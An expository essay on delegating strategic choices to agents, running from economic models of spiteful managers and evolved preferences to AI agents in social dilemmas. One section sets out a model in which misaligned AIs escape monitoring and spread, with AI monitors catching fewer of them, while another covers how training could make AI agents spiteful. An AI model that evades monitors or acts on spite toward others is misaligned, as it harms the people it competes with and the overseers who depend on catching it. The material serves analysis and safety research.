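John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) studied how firms' owners choose their managers' incentives when rivals respond to the choice. Take two firms with no production costs that sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their combined output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 10 units and earns 100. Suppose one owner instead hires a manager who maximises profit plus 7.5 for every unit sold, and the rival knows it. That manager sells 15 units, the rival cuts back to 7.5, and the firms earn 112.50 and 56.25. The first owner, who cares only about profit,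 earns more by hiring someone who also cares about sales. When both owners can do this, each settles on a bonus of 6 per unit. Each firm then sells 12 units and earns 72, less than the 100 it earned when both managers maximised profit.

A manager who disliked the rival's profits would also expand output, so spite could serve the same purpose as the bonus. If firms compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products, owners want managers who are less aggressive than profit maximisers, because a rival tends to respond to a higher price by raising its price too.

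Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, applied the idea to people's own tastes. A blush may embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but others have reason to trust a person who is known to blush. In the 5-3-1-0 game, two players with a conscience who recognise each other can both cooperate and get 3 each, while two selfish players get 1 each. The conscience has to be conditional, because a player known to cooperate with everybody gets 0 from every selfish partner.

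### Spite as a bargaining asset

In the 100-unit bargain, each side gets 20 if the talks fail. A selfish agent accepts any share of at least 20, and an agent with w = −0.5 accepts only 40 or more. Suppose the two sides always settle midway between their limits. Two selfish agents then split the units equally. If a selfish agent can see that its counterpart has w = −0.5, the counterpart gets 60, because the deals both would accept give it between 40 and 80. The table shows what each owner receives, with the row agent's owner first.

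| | Other is selfish | Other has w = −0.5 | Other has w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 50, 50 | 40, 60 | 35, 65 |
| w = −0.5 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| w = −1 | 65, 35 | 55, 45 | 50, 50 |

Of these three agents, the one with w = −1 is best for a selfish owner whatever the other owner chooses. If both owners choose it, each still gets 50, but their agents can agree only on the equal split. Two selfish agents can agree on any share from 20 to 80, and two agents with w = −0.5 on any share from 40 to 60. If both owners choose w = −1 and either agent turns out slightly more spiteful than that, the agents cannot agree and both owners get 20.

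The advantage disappears if the counterpart cannot see the agent's preferences. A counterpart who mistakes an agent with a weight of −0.5 for a selfish one has no reason to concede more than 50. If the counterpart makes a final offer of 30, the agent refuses it and its owner loses 10 units. Announcing the weight is not enough, since an owner could announce −1 and install a selfish agent. The advantage also requires that the owner be unable to step in and accept the 30 when the talks are about to fail.

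### Preferences that others can and cannot see

Economists who study the evolution of preferences ask which utility functions spread when players act on their utility but multiply according to their material payoffs. For example, a player who enjoys revenge takes it for enjoyment, but the taste for revenge spreads only if it brings higher material payoffs.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found that if players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium (one where any player who switched moves alone would get a lower payoff) is stable.

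Suppose everybody in the 5-3-1-0 game defects and earns 1. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so they may cooperate when they recognise one another and defect against everyone else. They then earn 3 with each other and 1 with the rest, so they spread. Theorists call this a "secret handshake". If players cannot recognise one another, the newcomers can cooperate with each other only by also cooperating with defectors, which earns them 0 in those encounters, and defection is stable.

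Even a little recognition can be enough. Suppose each newcomer independently recognises another newcomer with probability p. When two meet, each earns 1 + 3p − p² on average, which is 1.29 at p = 0.1 and above 1 for any positive p. Dekel and colleagues likewise found that an inefficient strict equilibrium may stop being stable at any degree of observability above zero, though most of their results still hold under small changes in observability. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this depends on the kind of signal. In the example, recognition is rare but never mistaken. If players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, all strict equilibria are stable, however often the signal comes. A newcomer relying on a signal that is right 51 per cent of the time would cooperate with 49 per cent of the defectors it met and lose a point each time.

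According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, earlier results in favour of other-regarding preferences also assumed that agents always give a best reply to what they believe about the other player. If some agents can commit to a fixed action whatever they believe, acting on other-regarding preferences is no longer the only stable strategy. This matters for software because a developer can write a program that always makes the same move.

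### An AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study what happens when people can buy such a commitment. Pairs of strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, through AI agents. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at b more than the points they get from it. Players can see each other's AI, but not whether the other person is selfish. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, whatever its user wants, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect.

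With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs and b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a conditional cooperator, which is more than the 5 from exploiting a partner. Without AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if the chance that its partner cooperates is at least 1/2. If fewer than half the population are conditional cooperators, everybody defects and earns 1.

The moral AI changes this because it makes one side's cooperation certain. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI does best to cooperate after seeing that the other side has a moral AI. Switching to the moral AI therefore gains a user 5 in utility against such a person, because mutual defection becomes mutual cooperation, but loses the user 1 against a selfish person. Some people adopt the moral AI when conditional cooperators make up more than 1/6 of the population, because the expected gain then exceeds the expected loss. Selfish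 people never adopt it.

If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, then in equilibrium 60 per cent of them, or a fifth of the whole population, use the moral AI. The average earnings are then as follows.

| | Points without AI | Points once people can choose the moral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 1 | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 1 | 1.4 |
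| Selfish people | 1 | 1.8 |

Nobody earns less than before, but selfish people gain most, because they exploit every moral AI they meet. If preferences that earn more points become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls. This makes the moral AI less attractive, and nobody uses it once the share reaches 1/6. Everybody then defects again, but conditional cooperators make up a sixth of the population instead of a third. Without the moral AI, both kinds of people would have kept earning 1, and conditional cooperators would still make up a third of the population.

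Ao and Wu also relax the assumptions. If each person sees the other's AI only half the time, the commitment influences fewer people, and adoption stops when the share of conditional cooperators has fallen to 1/3. If the moral AI's constraint fails 20 per cent of the time, others still respond to the AI by cooperating, and its user occasionally gets to defect. Adoption therefore continues until the share of conditional cooperators is down to 1/7.

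A right to refuse makes more difference. If people can decline a match after seeing the other's AI, and declining gives a payoff between 0 and 3, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who does not. Selfish people use it too, because nobody will play with them otherwise. Everyone then gets 3, so neither preference has an advantage. Selfish people still do better in other equilibria, so the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome.

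The long-run prediction may not be reliable. People do not adopt values only for their payoffs, and the model has no timescale, so the erosion could take a few years or many generations. The moral AI is also unusually easy to exploit, because it must cooperate even with an AI that is free to take advantage of it. If developers offered a third AI that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against everything else, its users would earn 3 with each other and 1 with the rest, and nobody could exploit them. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), whom Ao and Wu cite, showed that programs that can read each other's code can sustain this kind of cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The harder problem is probably letting a counterpart verify which program it faces.

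### Exploiting machines that cooperate

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) used simulations to compare conditional and unconditional cooperation. In their game, five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all five. A contributor gets back r/5 of its own point, so a player loses by contributing when r is below 5. But if everyone contributes, everyone gains when r is above 1.

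One study simulated 1,024 players evolving over 10,000 generations, replaced some of each player's four partners with AI agents, and tested three policies for those agents.

When the agents always cooperated, the total number of contributions rose but the players' own behaviour did not change. A player with four generous partners still gets back only r/5 of what it puts in. When each player could set the policy of the agents around it, the players made the agents contribute and kept their own points until r reached about 5.

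Only the third policy changed what players did. Here the agents copied the player they were grouped with. If a fraction ρ of the partners are copies, a player who contributes brings in another 4ρ points on average, and contributing pays when

r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

With half the partners replaced, r need only be 5/3. The threshold is the same for a player with no artificial partners who puts a weight w = ρ on each other player's points. So surrounding a selfish player with copies has the same effect on its choice as making it altruistic, without changing its preferences.

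Hintze and Adami acknowledge that the copying is unrealistically good. The agents know at once how likely the player is to contribute, whereas a real agent would have to infer this from earlier behaviour and would make mistakes. The owner-set policy is also an unusual kind of delegation, because a player sets the behaviour of the agents it meets rather than of an agent that represents it, and their contributions do not come out of its payoff. The simulation therefore does not show how owners would set agents whose losses they had to bear.

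Experiments with people give some support to the worry about unconditional cooperation. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), students played one-shot and repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with either another person or an artificial agent that played on a person's behalf. They cooperated equally often with both in the one-shot games, but less often with the artificial agent in the repeated games. The students also stated what they expected the other player to do, so the experimenters could tell whether they defected in self-defence or to exploit a player they expected to cooperate. Students were more likely to exploit the artificial agent than a human player, even though a person would bear the agent's losses.

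In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues report the same pattern in nine experiments with five kinds of game. Participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but reciprocated less when the partner was an AI. Distrust therefore does not explain the difference, and making an agent more reliably kind would not remove it.

A less accommodating agent might do better. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 participants played a game with language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, although they sometimes broke promises made before the game. This doesn't show that breaking promises helps, because the personas differed in several ways. The fair agents may have succeeded because people saw them as holding others to a norm.

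Artificial agents can also make people more cooperative when everybody uses one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Groups contributed more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their moves to agents, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Perhaps owners who have to fix a policy beforehand are less tempted to hold back at the last moment. They also have no partner in view to exploit.

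### When one side outgrows the other

In these models, either side can hurt the other by defecting or walking away. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what happens when one side loses that power. Humans and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. The AI puts a share α of its concern on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own goal. This is the same convention as for the lane-changing cars, so w = α/(1 − α).

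Humans who get a share x of the resources receive a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, a quarter of the resources gives them the same payoff. The AI's output is its capability κ times its own share. If humans get too little to keep supplying labour and infrastructure, the output falls to a fraction θ of that, so θ measures how independent the AI is of humans.

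An AI with α = 0 gives humans resources only to keep them useful. Without their cooperation it would lose a fraction 1 − θ of its output, so it will give up at most that much. If humans need a quarter of the output to be at least as well off as before AI, trade alone can provide it only while θ is below 3/4. This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, which multiplies its gains from trade and what it could produce alone by the same factor.

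Even below 3/4, humans may do worse than before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, and if talks failed, humans might lose land or energy they used to have. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans just enough to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is more.

Once θ reaches 1, humans have nothing to sell, and if they cannot impose losses on the AI either, they depend on its concern for them. Mohseni shows that α must then be at least κx/(κx + 0.63), where x is the share humans need. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is higher. With x = 1/4 and s = 4, the figures are:

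| Capability κ | Least α under any division of bargaining power | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The required α rises with κ whatever the units of the two payoffs, although its exact value depends on them. As κ grows, leaving a unit of resources to humans sacrifices more of the AI's goal, so the AI has to care more about humans to do it. This assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable. If the AI eventually had enough, the required α would stop rising. It would also stop rising if human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, since humans would then need an ever smaller share. Mohseni accepts both points but doubts that technology can shrink people's need for land, food and energy indefinitely. Another objection is that an AI with no need of humans could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees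 that humans would then keep what they had, but an AI that wants ever more resources would probably compete for theirs.

Competition between AIs can also eliminate concern for humans. Suppose an aligned AI leaves humans a quarter of the resources, a misaligned one leaves them nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread if σq is below 1/4, for example if monitors catch half of them and remove 40 per cent of their resources. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, q falls in proportion to the aligned share. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.8 when nearly all the AIs are aligned, misaligned AIs die out if they start below 37.5 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it.

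The model makes assumptions about the future that nobody can yet test, including that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and humans become less able to hurt it. It is most useful for separating two meanings of "humans will still be needed": that humans add something to production, and that they add enough to pay for what they need. The first may be true even if the second is not. If several groups of humans can supply the same thing, competition between them will also reduce what the AI has to give them.

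### How training could produce spite

An owner might deliberately choose a spiteful agent, as in the 100-unit bargain, but training might also produce one that nobody wanted. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. This definition is broader than a negative w because it includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group.

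Macé and colleagues suggest four ways training could favour spite. One is that spite may work as a commitment that makes others give way. This is most likely in games like Chicken, where one player's boldness makes the other more cautious. A driver who puts a weight below −0.2 on the other's payoff always goes straight, so a selfish driver who knows this swerves, and the spiteful one scores 5. If both drivers are this spiteful, they crash. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, looked for general conditions under which selection favours preferences that depart from material payoffs. Macé and colleagues cite them on games of this kind.

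Training may also reward spite directly, if developers keep whichever agent scores highest compared with the others. An agent may learn spite by imitating people, who often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Spite may also arise because training never tests how a habit generalises. Suppose agents learn to cooperate under the threat that any defection brings endless punishment. If nobody defects during training, the punishment is never carried out, so the agents get no training signal that it is too harsh.

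Spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds a breakdown less when the other side suffers too. In the 100-unit bargain, suppose an agent can accept 50 or hold out for 70, at the risk that the talks fail and both sides get 20. A selfish agent holds out if the chance of failure is below 40 per cent. An agent with w = −0.5 holds out if the chance is below 67 per cent, and an agent with w = −1 holds out unless failure is certain.

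Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents tend to protect them, so a preference may last longer than other habits. Developers who fail to align an AI with human goals might still make it less inclined to destructive conflict. They could, for example, judge agents by their own scores instead of their rank, replace zero-sum games in training, filter spiteful examples out of human data, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it. But agents sometimes ought to punish a partner who cheats, and the same punishment can come from spite or from a wish to deter.

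One worry is that removing spite invites exploitation. In the 100-unit bargain, an owner who replaces an agent at −0.5 with a selfish one gets 50 from a selfish counterpart instead of 60. Macé and colleagues reply that other agents will probably react little, because they may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may already have committed to a strategy. They also expect these measures to matter most when alignment has failed, so the AI that gets worse deals would be a misaligned one, whose losses need not worry us. They consider the measures only moderately more likely to do good than harm, and they are unsure that developers can shape a misaligned AI's goals at all.

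The first part of this reply weakens one of their reasons for concern. If other agents cannot see how spiteful an agent is, spite has no value as a commitment, and training should not favour it for that reason. Both claims can be true if agents learn to recognise each other's preferences during training and then meet unfamiliar agents once deployed. The other three ways spite could arise do not depend on other agents seeing it.

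Contests between agents are one of those routes. Caspar Oesterheld explains in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that tournaments usually reward rank, because paying entrants in proportion to their points is impractical. Suppose a player can secretly lower an opponent's score by 100 points without gaining any. An entrant who wants a high rank would do this even if it meant losing a few points, while one who only wants points would have no reason to. With only two entrants, ranking makes the game pure conflict, as w = −1 does. With many entrants, a given opponent is less likely to be a close rival, so harming it matters less. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt others without losing much themselves, and larger in complex environments.

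His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it never competes for rank with anyone it plays. The results are less precise because each strategy meets about half as many opponents, and outsiders could restore the incentive by publishing a combined ranking.
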